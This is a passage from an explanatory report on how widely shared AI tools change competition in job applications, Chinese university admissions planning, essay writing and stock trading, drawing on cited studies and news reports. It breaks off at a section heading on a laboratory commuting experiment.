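In the same sample, the average number of applications per job also rose, from 29 before ChatGPT to 63 afterwards. The share of jobs that led to a hire fell by 3%, but each application's chance of success fell by 55%. Employers seem to have seriously considered only about 17 applications per job, up from 12, so many of the extra ones probably went unread.

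Employers can also use AI to write more job posts. Cui and colleagues describe a study by Emma Wiles and John Horton, *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency* (2025), in which employers on a similar platform were offered AI help with writing posts. Employers posted more jobs but made no more matches, so the average post became less likely to lead to a hire. One possible reason is that easier writing led some employers to post jobs even when they weren't serious about hiring. Job seekers would then waste time applying for those jobs. An employer who judged the tool by how many posts it produced would miss these effects.

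*Job Search Technology, Selection, and Hiring* (Bagga and Mann, 2026) presents a model in which more applications can reduce hiring. An employer with few applicants may accept someone adequate, but if many more will apply next week, it makes sense to wait for someone better. The model assumes that some workers are more productive than others in any job, that employers can pay to screen applicants, and that they can leave a vacancy open without paying again to create it. When applying gets easier, employers become choosier and reject more of the applicants they haven't screened.

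The researchers first used the model to explain the effects of online job search in the United States. Between the late 1990s and the late 2010s, applications per job seeker in the model rise from 6.8 to 13 a month. More productive workers find jobs as quickly as before. Less productive workers also send about twice as many applications, but their chance of finding a job in a given month falls by 38%.

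To model AI's effect, Bagga and Mann assumed that it had doubled applications again, based on figures from the hiring platform Greenhouse reported by Business Insider. They also assumed that it had made employers' information about applicants 6.5% less accurate, a figure they derived from the pitch-writing experiments in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*. In their model, the extra applications lower the rate at which people find jobs by 10.6%. The less accurate information offsets about half of that, because employers have less reason to hold out for a better candidate when they can't easily recognize one. The modeled rate falls by 5.6% overall, compared with a 12.3% fall in the actual rate between the late 2010s and 2025.

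The researchers assumed the size of AI's effect on applications, so the model doesn't show that AI caused nearly half of the real decline. The result also depends on what employers look for. If they want someone generally productive, as in this model, extra applications mostly give them more chances to reject the same people, but extra applications can produce better matches if employers want the right person for a particular job. In the model by Birinci, See and Wee, where employers screen for fit, people find jobs about as quickly as before and stay in them longer.

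### What application counts can show

LinkedIn announced in October 2026 that applications per applicant were 30% higher than before the pandemic. A year earlier, it had reported a 45% rise in total applications over twelve months, which includes any growth in the number of applicants. *LinkedIn CEO says that job seekers are sending out 30% more applications* (Burleigh, Fortune, 2026) describes an AI arms race between applicants and recruiters. *The job application got faster. The job search got worse* (Walker, Axios, 2026) reports that hiring is taking longer even as applying gets quicker.

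AI makes applying easier, but these figures don't show that it caused the increase. In the same announcement, LinkedIn reported that global hiring was 30% below its pre-pandemic level. When jobs are scarce, people have reason to apply for more of them, with or without AI. If each application becomes 30% less likely to succeed, a job seeker has to send 43% more to expect the same number of offers. LinkedIn found a smaller increase than that, so the weak job market alone could explain it.

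The rise in applications also began long before ChatGPT. Bagga and Mann report that virtually no unemployed American job seekers in 1979–80 sent more than ten applications in four weeks. By 2021–22, almost 20% sent more than 20. Online job boards had already made applying much easier.

Even on Freelancer.com, where applications per job doubled, applications per worker rose by only about 23%, from 10.4 to 12.8, between two periods of roughly similar length. Much of the increase per job came from the sample having more workers and fewer jobs in the later period. Cui and colleagues saw no large jump in applications when the AI tool arrived, perhaps because the site limits how many each worker can send in a month.

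LinkedIn has fewer such constraints and a commercial interest in both job seekers and recruiters. *LinkedIn automates job application process for premium users* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes a tool that fills in applications for paying members and can add a cover letter. The company published its October figures while announcing an AI assistant for recruiters. To measure how much application tools increase the number of applications, a researcher would need to compare similar job seekers who got them at different times, or at least separate the number of applicants from the number of applications each sends.

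### When a model reads the application

Human employers on Freelancer.com came to trust tailored letters less, but a screening model may react differently. In the Dutch cover-letter experiments, ChatGPT gave higher grades to letters it had helped write. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) simulated competitions for interviews to test how this could affect applicants. Five résumés with human-written summaries competed against five with summaries written by the screening model for four interview places. The content was the same in both versions, so a neutral screener should have chosen two of each.

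*AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) summarizes tests of OpenAI's GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3.3. On average, the three models favoured the versions they had written. Candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23–60% more likely to reach the shortlist.

The advantage an applicant gets from using the same AI model as the screener is almost purely positional. If ten candidates compete for four places, each has a 40% chance when nobody uses that model, and the same chance when everybody does.

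People use different models, however, and Pagan and colleagues show that some of the advantage can remain even if everybody uses AI. They had 11 models write letters for 500 pairings of a real CV with a real job advert, then had nine of those models score the letters. When the scoring models were given only the letters, their scores agreed fairly well on which models wrote best. When they were also given the CV, the differences shrank, and the best model's advantage over the average fell from 0.45 to 0.12 points on a ten-point scale.

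Small differences can still matter near the interview cutoff. The researchers ranked 50 candidates by their CVs, then gave the stronger 25 letters from one model and the weaker 25 letters from another. About two of the stronger candidates would have dropped out of the top half even if everyone had used the same model. The worst combination of models pushed out an average of 1.8 more. The candidates had not chosen to apply for the job, and no human recruiter checked the rankings, so how many real applicants lose out this way is unknown.

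The lowest-scoring letters came from two small models that people can run on their own computers. Pagan and colleagues worry that this will hurt applicants who can't afford a subscription, but most of those applicants would probably use a free chatbot rather than install a model. A model's advantage may not last, because applicants can switch to it if they learn that employers' software scores its letters highest. Those who switch first will gain at the expense of those who switch last.

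When the screeners saw only the letters, they rewarded similarity to the job advert more than any other quality. Employers on Freelancer.com had learned within a month to give that similarity less weight. If they use a model that still rewards it for the first round of screening, applicants will again have a reason to copy the advert's language, even though doing so is a poor indicator of how well they would do the job.

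## University admissions when millions use the same application planner

Chinese universities fill most of their places through a government computer system that matches applicants to degree programmes, using their scores in the national entrance exam, the gaokao, and their ranked lists of choices. AI can suggest which programmes to list, though there are no letters or essays for it to improve. About 12.9 million people registered for the June 2026 exam, according to Xinhua's *AI supports China's gaokao season, but comes with caveats* (2026). That month Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, ByteDance and the education ministry all offered free AI planners, as Zhang (2026) reported in *AI plays growing role in college applications after gaokao*. ByteDance's may have been a minor effort, since Caixin's *Chinese Tech Giants Turn College Admissions Into Latest AI Battleground* (2026) says the company ran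 no major gaokao campaign.

### From a score to a list

Students have about a week after the scores come out to submit their choices. The computer starts with the highest scorer in each province and works down, giving each student the first programme on her list that still has a place. A programme's cut-off is the score or provincial rank of the last student admitted.

For *From Scores to Careers*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 students, relatives and advisers about Quark, a popular free planner. A student enters her province and score, and Quark finds her rank. The exam changes every year, so ranks are easier to compare over time than scores. Quark uses past admissions data, including each programme's earlier cut-offs, to estimate her chance of getting in, and sorts universities into "reach", "target" and "safety" groups. In one demonstration, Quark listed 16 reach, 46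 target and 447 safety universities for a student from Henan province with 600 points and a rank of 23,638. Once the family has narrowed the list, Quark fills in the application form.

These cut-offs depend on where each year's applicants choose to apply, and universities don't set them in advance. Last year's cut-off is therefore a good guide only if this year's applicants choose in much the same way, which they may not do if millions of them use the same planner.

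Suppose 400 students, ranked 4,001 to 4,400 in their province, compete for four programmes with 100 places each. Last year a quarter of the students at every level preferred each programme, so they all got their favourite, and all four programmes filled at about rank 4,400. This year's students have the same mix of preferences, but they all copy the same list from a planner, with A first and D last.

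| Programme | Last year's cut-off | Cut-off when everyone copies the list |
|---|---|---|
| A | about 4,400 | 4,100 |
| B | about 4,400 | 4,200 |
| C | about 4,400 | 4,300 |
| D | about 4,400 | 4,400 |

A student ranked 4,250 would clear all of last year's cut-offs. If she alone had copied the list, she would have got into A. Because the others copied it too, she misses A and B and gets C. All 400 students still have a place, so a count of admissions would show no effect, but only about 100 get the programme they would have chosen for themselves.

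If the students had copied only the first two choices, 200 of them would have got no place while C and D stayed empty. Real lists can be much longer, with 96 choices allowed in Shandong and Hebei and 112 in Liaoning. One adviser told Chen and colleagues that such long lists make it almost impossible for a family to end up completely dissatisfied. In those provinces, crowding seems more likely to keep students out of a programme they prefer than out of university altogether.

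Real families also edit their lists. Those in the study who prepared most carefully cut about 200 recommended universities down to about 20. But some of Quark's features could push them towards the same choices. It ranks programmes by how often people search for them and marks popular ones with a flame. It also shows where earlier students with similar ranks went, starting with the most common university. Many people can see much the same results, because more than 1,800 students shared the most common score.

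### How many people used the planners

iiMedia Research, a Chinese market research company, estimated that 78.4% of candidates had used AI to search for universities or draft a plan. That would be about 10 million people. iiMedia also expected AI application tools to have more than 92 million users in 2026, or about seven for every candidate, so the forecast must include many parents and other people who weren't applying. Zhang reports the estimate and the forecast without explaining how iiMedia arrived at them.

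The companies' own counts are harder to interpret. Southern+ reports in *让AI帮填高考志愿火了* ("Letting AI fill in university applications takes off", 2026) that Baidu claimed about 250 million users for its gaokao services in 2026, almost 20 per candidate. Alibaba said 14 million people had asked its Qwen model about the exam. Tencent's planner had answered nearly 80 million questions by the day after the scores came out.

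Crowding depends on how many candidates follow the recommendations, and none of these figures measures that. According to iiMedia, more than 60% of parents treat AI recommendations as a key reference, but a parent can study a list closely and still change most of it. One mother told Zhang that she found AI useful but would also listen to teachers, acquaintances who work in education and, above all, her child.

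### Whether candidates get the same list

CNA's *After gaokao, experts warn against overreliance on AI for university applications* (2026) reports that several Chinese experts warned of "a surge in similar applications". In *AI“一键生成”最优高考志愿？* ("Can AI generate the best application in one click?", 2026), Xu Qicheng, a teacher in Anhui province who has advised applicants for years, told the Beijing Daily that most families use the same few AI tools and that students with the same score get almost identical suggestions. These students may then crowd into the same university programmes and fail to get into any of their choices.

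A commentary in the Beijing News, *高考志愿填报莫过度迷信AI* ("Don't put too much faith in AI for university applications", 2026), calls this "algorithmic resonance" and argues that it could make safe choices risky. *扎堆用AI填志愿会造成报考撞车吗* ("Will applications collide if everyone uses AI?", 2026), from the Hunan news service 新湖南, adds that the main free planners use similar data and reasoning and recommend many of the same popular universities, but gives no figures for the overlap.

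The little testing journalists have done suggests instead that different programs give different advice. Li, Zhou and Zhao (2025), in *AI填高考志愿，靠谱吗？* ("Is AI reliable for university applications?"), posed as a candidate and asked several AI programs for nine universities at different levels of difficulty. Only two of the nine matched across the programs. A mother who had bought application services from several companies told the Beijing Daily that each gave her a different plan.

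These results don't refute Xu. The reporters compared different programs' advice to one candidate, while Xu was worried about one program's advice to many candidates. A planner with three million users could crowd a university course with 100 places even if every rival planner recommended something else.

Newer planners may give more varied answers. An Alibaba product manager told Southern+ that two candidates with the same score, subjects and province will get different replies from Qwen if they want different things. Chen Hao, who researches AI at Xidian University, agrees that personal recommendations should relieve some of the crowding that older tools caused. But people have to tell the planner what they want, and many 18-year-olds don't know. One father told Chen and colleagues that his son could say only which subjects he disliked. Everyone they interviewed also kept Quark's default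 setting, which puts choice of university before choice of subject.

Less familiar options could also attract fewer applicants. Li Qing, who heads admissions at Beijing University of Chemical Technology, warns in 中国网's *用AI填报志愿靠谱吗？* ("Is it reliable to apply with AI?", 2026) that AI tools favour whatever gets the most publicity and overlook obscure subjects that a student might love. If so, planners could recommend different universities and still send applicants towards the same few fields.

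### No measured effect on the 2026 cut-offs

No one has published a measurement of whether planners changed the 2026 cut-offs. Wu and Yang (2026) reviewed the results for the China Youth Daily in *2026年高考投档线释放哪些信号* ("What the 2026 cut-offs signal") and did not mention planners. They described high cut-offs for AI degrees, fields that the government's new five-year plan favours, and new research universities that take few students. At Nanjing University, for example, the cut-off for AI in Jiangsu province rose by 7 points to 668. The cut-off for Xidian University's integrated-circuit programme rose by 6 points in Zhejiang, even though the programme had added eight places.

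Planners that highlight popular subjects may have contributed to these increases. But even without AI advice, students had good reasons to choose such subjects, so the increases are poor evidence of crowding. Changes in scores are also a rough measure of demand. At the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, the cut-off for AI in Zhejiang rose by one point but by only 19 ranks.

Stronger evidence would come from comparing pairs of programmes that had previously been equally popular, but where planners recommended one much more often than the other. If planners caused crowding, the recommended programme's cut-off should have moved to a better rank than its past record predicts, while the other's moved to a worse rank or its places went unfilled. The companies have records of their recommendations, but people used the planners in every province, so no part of China can serve as a comparison.

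A trial planned in Yunnan province can't show whether algorithmic advice loses its value when many students receive it. Yang (2025), in *A Randomized Controlled Trial on College Application Strategy Guidance and Information Intervention*, registered a plan to give about 2,000 students at ten schools feedback written by an algorithm. Half would receive comments on their draft list on the second day of the application period, and the rest a day later. Comparing the two groups' drafts before the second group receives its comments would show how students respond to the advice. But everyone gets the advice before submitting a final list, so the two groups' admissions should differ little even if the advice is excellent. The trial also has too few students, spread over a whole province, to detect whether the advice crowds applicants into the same programs. The registration contains no results.

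### Admissions information on a larger scale

Better evidence on scale comes from simpler information that researchers tested before chatbots existed. Caroline Hoxby and Sarah Turner mailed packs to low-income American high-school students with test scores in about the top tenth. Many of these students never applied to selective colleges, although financial aid often made those colleges cheaper for them than the ones they attended. The packs explained how to apply and what each kind of college would really cost, and included application fee waivers. In *Expanding College Opportunities for High-Achieving, Low Income Students* (2013), Hoxby and Turner reported that the packs cost about $6 per student and raised the share who enrolled at a college suited to their results by about 5 percentage points.

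The College Board, which runs the SAT entrance test, later tried a similar campaign nationally. Its trial covered 785,000 low- and middle-income students with scores in the top half. *A National-Level Informational Experiment to Promote Enrollment in Selective Colleges* (Gurantz et al., 2021) found no change in where students enrolled, apart from a tiny improvement in college quality for Black and Hispanic students.

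The campaign probably showed no gain because it failed to change what students did. A shortage of places is an unlikely explanation, although the result looks like a positional gain that vanished at scale. If the campaign had led many more students to apply to selective colleges, they would have taken some places from other applicants and still shown a gain over uninformed students, as in the draw for ten jobs. The campaign also included students with much lower scores than those Hoxby and Turner had reached, and these students had less chance of getting into the most selective colleges.

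Limited places matter more in Chile, where Allende, Gallego and Neilson studied primary school choice in *Approximating the Equilibrium Effects of Informed School Choice* (2019). They gave families of pre-school children personalized information about schools. These families chose schools with better results, and five years later their children scored about 0.2 standard deviations higher than children whose families received no information.

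The researchers then modeled what would happen if they informed families on a large scale. Good schools ran out of places, which reduced the gain. In several scenarios, however, the average effect stayed positive, partly because schools competed for better-informed parents by improving their teaching. That result depends on how schools respond in the simulation. Universities might respond less, since a famous one can fill its places without improving anything.

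A third kind of information is an estimate of the applicant's own risk. In *Smart Matching Platforms and Heterogeneous Beliefs in Centralized School Choice*, Arteaga and colleagues (2022) found that families applying to schools in Chile and in New Haven, Connecticut, tended to underestimate their risk of getting no place, so they stopped looking too soon. Chile's application website warned families whose lists carried a high risk. About 22% of them responded by adding schools, which lowered their risk of getting no place by 58%. They also enrolled at schools that did more to raise test scores.

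The warnings went out through a national application system, so this result doesn't depend on only a few people in the market receiving advice. The benefit probably persists because the schools that families added had spare capacity, though the comparison between warned and unwarned families can't rule out displacement. A warning about risk has one advantage over a planner's list because it gives families a reason to look further without sending them all to the same school.

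### Essays that start to sound alike

American colleges consider much more than test scores, so AI can affect both where students apply and how they present themselves. Prothero (2026), in *Teens Are Using AI to Research Colleges. Is That a Good Thing?*, reports that about half of the more than 5,000 high-school students surveyed were using AI to help them choose a college. About a third of parents helping with applications also used AI for this, according to a report by the consulting firm EAB that Walsh (2026) describes in *AI Gains Ground as a College-Search Tool for Parents*. Some tools also help with writing. Kollegio, which Chen and colleagues mention, suggests topics for a personal statement and helps students draft their essays.

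Admissions essays seem to be getting more alike. Times Higher Education's *Low-income students more likely to submit AI admissions essays* (2026) reports that a review of tens of thousands of essays sent to one selective college found more uniform language after AI tools became available in 2022. Using a different model may not help an applicant stand out. KQED's *The AI ‘Hivemind’* describes a study in which more than 70 language models gave similar answers to brainstorming and creative-writing prompts, though the prompts weren't for admissions essays.

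The change at that college may have causes other than AI. Many American colleges rewrote their essay questions after the Supreme Court ended race-conscious admissions in 2023, and a new question can make that year's answers more alike. Similar language also doesn't show that anyone's chances changed. An admissions reader might ignore the style and look for facts about the applicant's life, which AI can't supply unless the student provides them.

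When a college has a fixed number of places, a better essay helps an applicant mostly by moving them ahead of others. If AI also gives many applicants the same idea, they may hurt one another's chances, because an opening that impresses an admissions officer once won't do so the fiftieth time. The college may also learn less about applicants from their essays, just as employers on Freelancer.com learned less from cover letters once these became easy to tailor.

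Low-income students were more likely to submit AI-written essays. AI may be giving them help that richer classmates get from a parent or a paid coach. But if admissions officers mark down essays that sound artificial, low-income students will be penalized more often.

### Moving places to families who couldn't pay

The best argument for free planners is that they help families who can't afford an application consultant, even if they create no new university places. Alibaba's product manager estimates that fewer than 5% of Chinese families hire a consultant. Advisers told Chen and colleagues that the usual price is about 5,000 yuan ($700), and Xinhua reports that some charge tens of thousands. In *How AI is changing the way China’s students select a university degree*, He Huifeng (2026) describes a ride-hailing driver in Guangzhou who couldn't afford a consultant and used several chatbots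 instead. The family had known only about universities near home, and the chatbots showed them where else in the country the son's score could get him in.

If the driver's son takes a place in Shenzhen, someone else loses it, but the Chinese system fills places in order of score, so he can displace only an applicant who scored no higher than he did. That applicant would have got in because better-qualified students didn't know to apply. Anyone who thinks university places should go to the highest scorers has reason to welcome the change, even though the average effect on admissions is zero. The absolute part, calculated separately for each group, would be positive for families who lacked advice and negative for those who used to have an advantage.

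Free advice could also save families money. If 5 percent of the 12.9 million candidates' families (645,000) replaced a 5,000-yuan consultant with a planner that worked as well, they would save about 3.2 billion yuan ($450 million) a year. Consultants would lose the same amount in fees, but they could do work that doesn't just help one family get ahead of another. According to Southern+, China's state broadcaster exposed agencies that were already charging 4,980 to 12,980 yuan for plans they had taken from free AI models.

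The same 5% figure limits how much levelling is possible, because most applicants never competed with many people who had a consultant. Well-off families also have advantages besides paid advice. Chen and colleagues describe two parents who both had access to Quark. One, a father with a doctorate, began estimating his daughter's score months before the exam, paid for extra data and prepared a plan for each likely result. The other, who had left education after middle school and worked more than ten hours a day, spent two years taking notes from livestreams.

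Some poorer families in the study also took AI recommendations to be objective, while better-informed parents checked them against other sources. If crowding most harms people who copy a list unchanged, it may most harm the families that free planners are supposed to help. Admissions records could show which effect is larger. If planners have made the competition more equal, students from poor and well-off families with the same score should now be entering more similar programmes than before the planners spread.

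## Investment tips after many people have acted on them

Unlike a university programme, a stock market always has room for another buyer, but people who follow a tip bid up the price they pay. Returns should therefore fall as a tip spreads, and researchers can look for this in decades of price records.

### Stock-market patterns before and after publication

Finance researchers have published many patterns that seem to predict which shares will do well. One is momentum, the tendency of shares that have recently risen to keep rising. Each published pattern is in effect a free tip. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, collected 97 of these predictors from 80 studies and calculated what an investor would have earned from each one up to 2013. In most cases the investor would buy the fifth of shares that the predictor ranked highest and sell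 short the fifth that it ranked lowest. (To sell a share short is to borrow it and sell it, hoping to buy it back for less.)

They split each predictor's history into three periods, and used a regression to compare its later returns with its own earlier record.

| Period | Average monthly return | Fall since the first period |
|---|---|---|
| Years covered by the original study | 0.58% | |
| After the study's data ended, before publication | 0.43% | 26% |
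| After publication | 0.25% | 58% |

The middle period, which lasted almost five years on average, helps to separate the effect of luck from the effect of investors learning about a pattern. Researchers who test enough patterns will find some that worked only by chance, and those should stop working as soon as the original data end, even if nobody reads the study. A return that rewards investors for taking a risk should survive publication, because the risk is still there. But if a predictor identifies mispriced shares, readers will trade on it, and its return should shrink once the study is published.

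McLean and Pontiff therefore treat the 26% fall before publication as the most that luck can explain. Publication accounts for at least the other 32 percentage points, since some traders probably read drafts and started early. About two fifths of the 0.43% monthly return that remained before publication disappeared afterwards.

Trading also became cheaper over these decades, so returns might have fallen anyway. To allow for this, the researchers compared published and unpublished predictors in the same month. The fall after publication was then 53%, almost as large as without this adjustment. But the estimated fall before publication increased to about 31%, so by this comparison only about 22 percentage points can be attributed to publication.

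Other evidence suggests that investors were learning. Trading in the relevant shares increased after publication, and short sellers concentrated more on the shares that the predictors ranked lowest. Returns held up better for predictors that relied on volatile or hard-to-trade shares, where it costs investors more to compete the profit away.

By Sharpe's arithmetic, the remaining quarter of a percent comes from other investors, so it isn't an absolute gain for investors as a group. Nobody knows what share of investors used each predictor. The return after publication falls somewhere between the gain when few investors use a predictor and what would be left if all of them did.

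### Pension savers who all switched at once

Most of those predictors probably contained some real information. In Chile, a tip with little or none moved billions of dollars.

Chilean workers must pay 10% of their income, up to a limit, into personal retirement accounts. They can move their savings between five types of fund, from A, which holds the most shares, to E, which holds almost only Chilean bonds. In 2011 a firm named Felices y Forrados ("Happy and Loaded") began charging subscribers about $20 a year for emails recommending when to switch. Da, Larrain and colleagues studied the effects of this advice in *Destabilizing Financial Advice* (2018). Their 2016 working paper, *Coordinated Noise Trading*, gives detailed figures for the first 15 recommendations, all to switch between A and E.

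Once the firm became popular, its emails set off switches worth $1–5 billion, or 10–20% of the funds' assets. A switch of $2.5 billion forced the funds to trade about $395 million of Chilean shares within days, in a market that normally trades $205 million a day.

On the first day after an email, Chilean shares moved about 1% in the recommended direction relative to the world market. They stayed there for about eight trading days, then returned to their starting point within 15. The reversal suggests that the followers' own trades had moved the price, because real news should have had a lasting effect. The researchers also used a statistical model to pick dates between 2003 and 2006, before the firm existed, when it would probably have sent an email. Prices showed no such pattern on those dates.

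An outcome score can be badly wrong here. Anyone who checked share prices a week after the email would have concluded that the firm was right, but two weeks later the prices would no longer have supported that conclusion.

Followers couldn't even collect the temporary gain, because the pension system carried out each switch at prices from two days after the request, so they paid for the rise they had caused. The extra cost from Chilean shares was small. They made up only about 17% of fund A, so a 1% rise in their price made the fund about 0.17% more expensive. The currency may have cost followers more. Aldunate, Da and colleagues (2023), in *Pension Fund Flows, Exchange Rates, and Covered Interest Rate Parity*, found that the recommendations moved the Chilean peso by 0.59% against the dollar over a few days. About three quarters of fund A was in foreign assets, so the currency move could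 change its price in pesos by another 0.44%.

Much of the firm's advertised success came from its first email, sent just before a large fall in share prices, when hardly anyone had heard of the firm. A person who had followed every email from July 2011 to March 2014 would have earned 26.5%, compared with 15.8% from staying in fund A and 21.0% from staying in fund E. But someone who joined in March 2012, as the firm was becoming well known, would have earned less than by staying in either fund.

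*Following the Pied Piper of Pensioners*, a separate study of the firm's followers, found that they earned 1.4–1.9% a year less than they would have with any buy-and-hold strategy. They were wealthy, well educated and financially knowledgeable, and they knew they were falling behind.

The firm's advice probably never offered much of a gain, although this looks like a positional gain that disappeared as the tip spread. The firm seems mostly to have chased recent price trends, and Aldunate and colleagues found no consistent advantage over buying and holding across all 82 recommendations up to February 2020. Following the advice would have done roughly nothing for one person acting alone, but it became harmful when many people did so together.

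A small share of savers was enough to cause this. Between March 2014 and February 2020, about 384,000 people, roughly 4% of those in the pension system, made switches that matched the firm's advice, and some of them would have switched anyway. In a market, the effect depends on how much money followers move compared with normal trading, so crowding can begin when only a tiny share of people have received the advice. In a draw for ten jobs, by contrast, a tip that reached 4% of applicants would keep almost all its value.

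Regulations already limited switches to 5% of a fund's assets a day, first come, first served, so if savers moved 20% of a fund's assets, the last of them could wait up to four extra days. The limit spread out the trades but gave savers a reason to rush. Da and colleagues concluded that the restrictions had made the flows worse.

Pension funds responded by moving money from hard-to-sell investments into cash. That may have lowered long-term returns for savers who never followed the advice. If so, comparing followers with non-followers would understate the damage. The pension regulator published a critical report on the firm in 2013 and later set capital requirements for pension advisers. The firm couldn't meet them and closed in 2021. Chile's consumer protection agency sued it, and in July 2023 the courts found it guilty of false advertising.

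### Trading on a language model's reading of the news

A language model may give investors a tip with more substance. In *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 about 159,000 headlines from October 2021 to May 2024 on 4,123 US companies, and asked whether each was good or bad for the company's share price in the short term. That version's training data ended in September 2021, so it couldn't have memorized the price movements that followed.

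According to the October 2025 version of their paper, GPT-4 was very good at judging how the market would first react to overnight news. Buying the shares with good news and selling short those with bad news would have made money on 93% of days, but only for investors who traded before the news came out. Other investors could profit only from the drift, the further movement in the same direction after the market opened. Buying at the opening price and selling at the close would have earned an average of 0.34% a day before costs, and made money on 58% of days.

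These returns depended heavily on low trading costs, because the strategy replaced its whole portfolio every day. Before costs, it made about 700% over the period. If each purchase and later sale together cost 0.1%, it made a little over 100%, and at 0.2% it lost money. An ordinary investor with a chatbot could probably have earned little from it even if nobody else had used it.

The strategy also performed worse over time. Lopez-Lira and Tang measured its performance with the Sharpe ratio, which divides average return by how much returns vary. The last column roughly estimates how far each ratio might be off by chance, assuming that one day's return is unrelated to the next.

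| Period | Sharpe ratio | Approximate standard error |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2021 | 6.54 | 2.0 |
| 2022 | 3.68 | 1.0 |
| 2023 | 2.33 | 1.0 |
| January–May 2024 | 1.22 | 1.6 |

In the researchers' model, adoption has this effect because investors who trade on the same assessment push the price towards it.

The timing fits this explanation less well than the overall trend. More than half of the fall occurred between late 2021 and 2022, but ChatGPT didn't come out until the end of November 2022. Some hedge funds were already using earlier language models, but most investors weren't. The further fall in 2023, ChatGPT's first full year, is small enough to be due to chance. Lopez-Lira and Tang call the evidence suggestive and acknowledge that changing market conditions could have contributed. They also lacked the comparison that McLean and Pontiff had, because language models became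 able to read every company's headlines at about the same time.

Investors still seem to miss some information in public text. In *ChatGPT as a Time Capsule*, Lehner and Lopez-Lira (2026) examined 12 OpenAI models released between 2021 and 2025. Information the models had absorbed from public text was associated with later share returns, even after the researchers accounted for standard measures of whether a share was cheap. Grossman and Stiglitz's argument implies that some profit from such information will remain.

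### Whether chatbot users trade alike

The Chilean savers moved their money together because they got the same email. Chatbot users get separate answers, so how closely their trades match depends on how similar those answers are. No study seems to have directly measured the overlap between the portfolios that chatbots recommend to different people, and the indirect evidence is mixed.

The best evidence for herding comes from times when ChatGPT stopped working. In *When ChatGPT Stops Talking*, Xiaoxue He (2026) identified 21 full outages during US trading hours in 2023 and 2024, and compared trading in 2,340 stocks during them with trading at the same time of day on the previous five trading days. Small investors' trading volume fell by 5.6% during outages, so some were apparently using ChatGPT to trade.

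Share prices also moved together less during outages. A single common pattern explained 14.1% of the variation in five-minute returns within industries, compared with 20.8% at normal times. When ChatGPT was working, heavy selling by small investors tended to be followed by a further price fall over the next few minutes and then a recovery over the next few days. The study treats this as a sign that these investors were overreacting together.

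Small investors crowding onto the same side of a trade would be a more direct sign of herding, but the gap between their buying and selling was not detectably larger when ChatGPT was working. The gap was only steadier, which is harder to interpret. Xiaoxue He also had no records of individual accounts or of what anyone asked ChatGPT, and professional traders, who may use it too, help set the prices that moved together.

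Different AI models often give different predictions. Cheng, Hu and Li (2026), in *When Machines Disagree*, gave models from six leading providers the same headlines and asked each for a score from 0 to 100. When the cinema chain AMC announced that it was selling its stake in a Saudi joint venture, OpenAI's and Google's models predicted that the news would hurt the share price the next day, while the other four predicted that it would help. Where the models' predictions differed more, small investors bought more and sold more, but the balance between buying and selling changed little, as we would expect if people who use different models trade with one another.

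As with China's university planners, users of one product can still crowd into the same choices even when other products give different advice. ChatGPT alone had about 60% of US chatbot users in 2025, according to figures that Cheng and colleagues cite.

Laboratory evidence suggests that language models are less inclined than people to follow a crowd. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, used four language models to repeat an experiment in which 32 finance professionals had traded an asset after receiving a private clue to its value and seeing what others had done. The models acted on their own clue in 61–97% of decisions, compared with 46–51% for the professionals. The models ignored it in favour of the trading history in at most 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for the professionals, and when they did, they usually traded against the trend.

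The experiment gave different traders different clues, but a million people who ask one chatbot about the same news give it the same clue. Each copy of the model could then ignore the crowd and still make the same trade as all the others. Hansen and Lee say they didn't study this risk, so their result is compatible with the evidence from the outages.

Models can also pick up an opinion from a source that many of them read. In *Fin-Bias* (2026), researchers replaced the rating at the start of financial analysts' reports with a false one. The models repeated the false rating about 30% of the time on average, with a range of 10% to 60% between models. A widely read report could therefore push users of different chatbots towards the same share.

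### Advice that others can copy

Giving many people similar advice does less harm when the advice is about how to save than when it is about what to buy today. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, had about 1,000 US adults write the questions they would ask a chatbot about spending, saving and investing. The researchers gave these questions to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and simulated what would happen to people who followed its answers throughout their lives.

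The advice was mostly conventional. Nearly everyone who followed it would invest in the stock market, mainly through diversified funds, and reduce the share of their savings in stocks as they aged past 45. Almost all would have more than $10,000 saved by age 30. Google's Gemini 3 Flash and a newer OpenAI model gave similar results. The broad plan was much the same whatever the question, but the details varied. Men's questions, for example, led to about 5% more wealth at 60 than women's, mainly because the model recommended more stocks in reply.

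To see why this kind of similarity matters less, suppose that 100 savers each own $10,000 of shares in a different company, and that the companies' returns over the next year are unrelated. Company A's shares will return 20% on average, though the savers don't know it. Every other company's shares are equally likely to gain 40% or lose 20%, an average return of 10%.

If a chatbot tells one saver to buy A, she can swap her shares for A's and expect to have $12,000 after a year instead of $11,000. If it tells all 100 savers, they bid up the price of A to about $10,909, at which point it offers the same 10% return as every other share. The person who already owned A can still expect $12,000, as she could before the tip. The $1,000 gain was entirely positional, because the 100 companies together pay out no more than they would have without the tip.

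Now suppose one saver follows the chatbot's advice to spread her $10,000 across all 100 companies. Her average return barely changes, but her chance of losing money falls from 50% to less than one in 2,000. If all 100 savers do the same, each ends up with 1% of every company. Their total holdings in each company are the same as before, so no price has to move, and everyone gets the same protection. Real companies tend to lose value together in a recession, so diversification reduces risk less than in this example, but the reduction doesn't depend on other people staying undiversified. Similarly, a saver who switches to a cheaper fund still saves money when many others switch too.

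The gain from saving earlier, or from moving from cash into shares, depends partly on how many other people do the same. Choukhmane and colleagues based the returns in their simulation on historical US data, and those returns stay the same however many people follow the advice. If most people in a country followed it, the extra demand would probably raise share prices and lower later returns. People who already owned shares would gain from the rise, while a 25-year-old who started afterwards would pay more for a claim on the same company profits.

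## Laboratory crowds that receive the same message

In a laboratory, researchers can choose what every member of a small crowd hears, then run the same days again with a different message. They can't make the same comparison between two identical countries, one with AI advice on investing and one without. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) ran this kind of experiment with a commuting game in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*. Adding one sentence to a useful traffic tip sent nearly everyone onto the same road.

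### A tip and a warning

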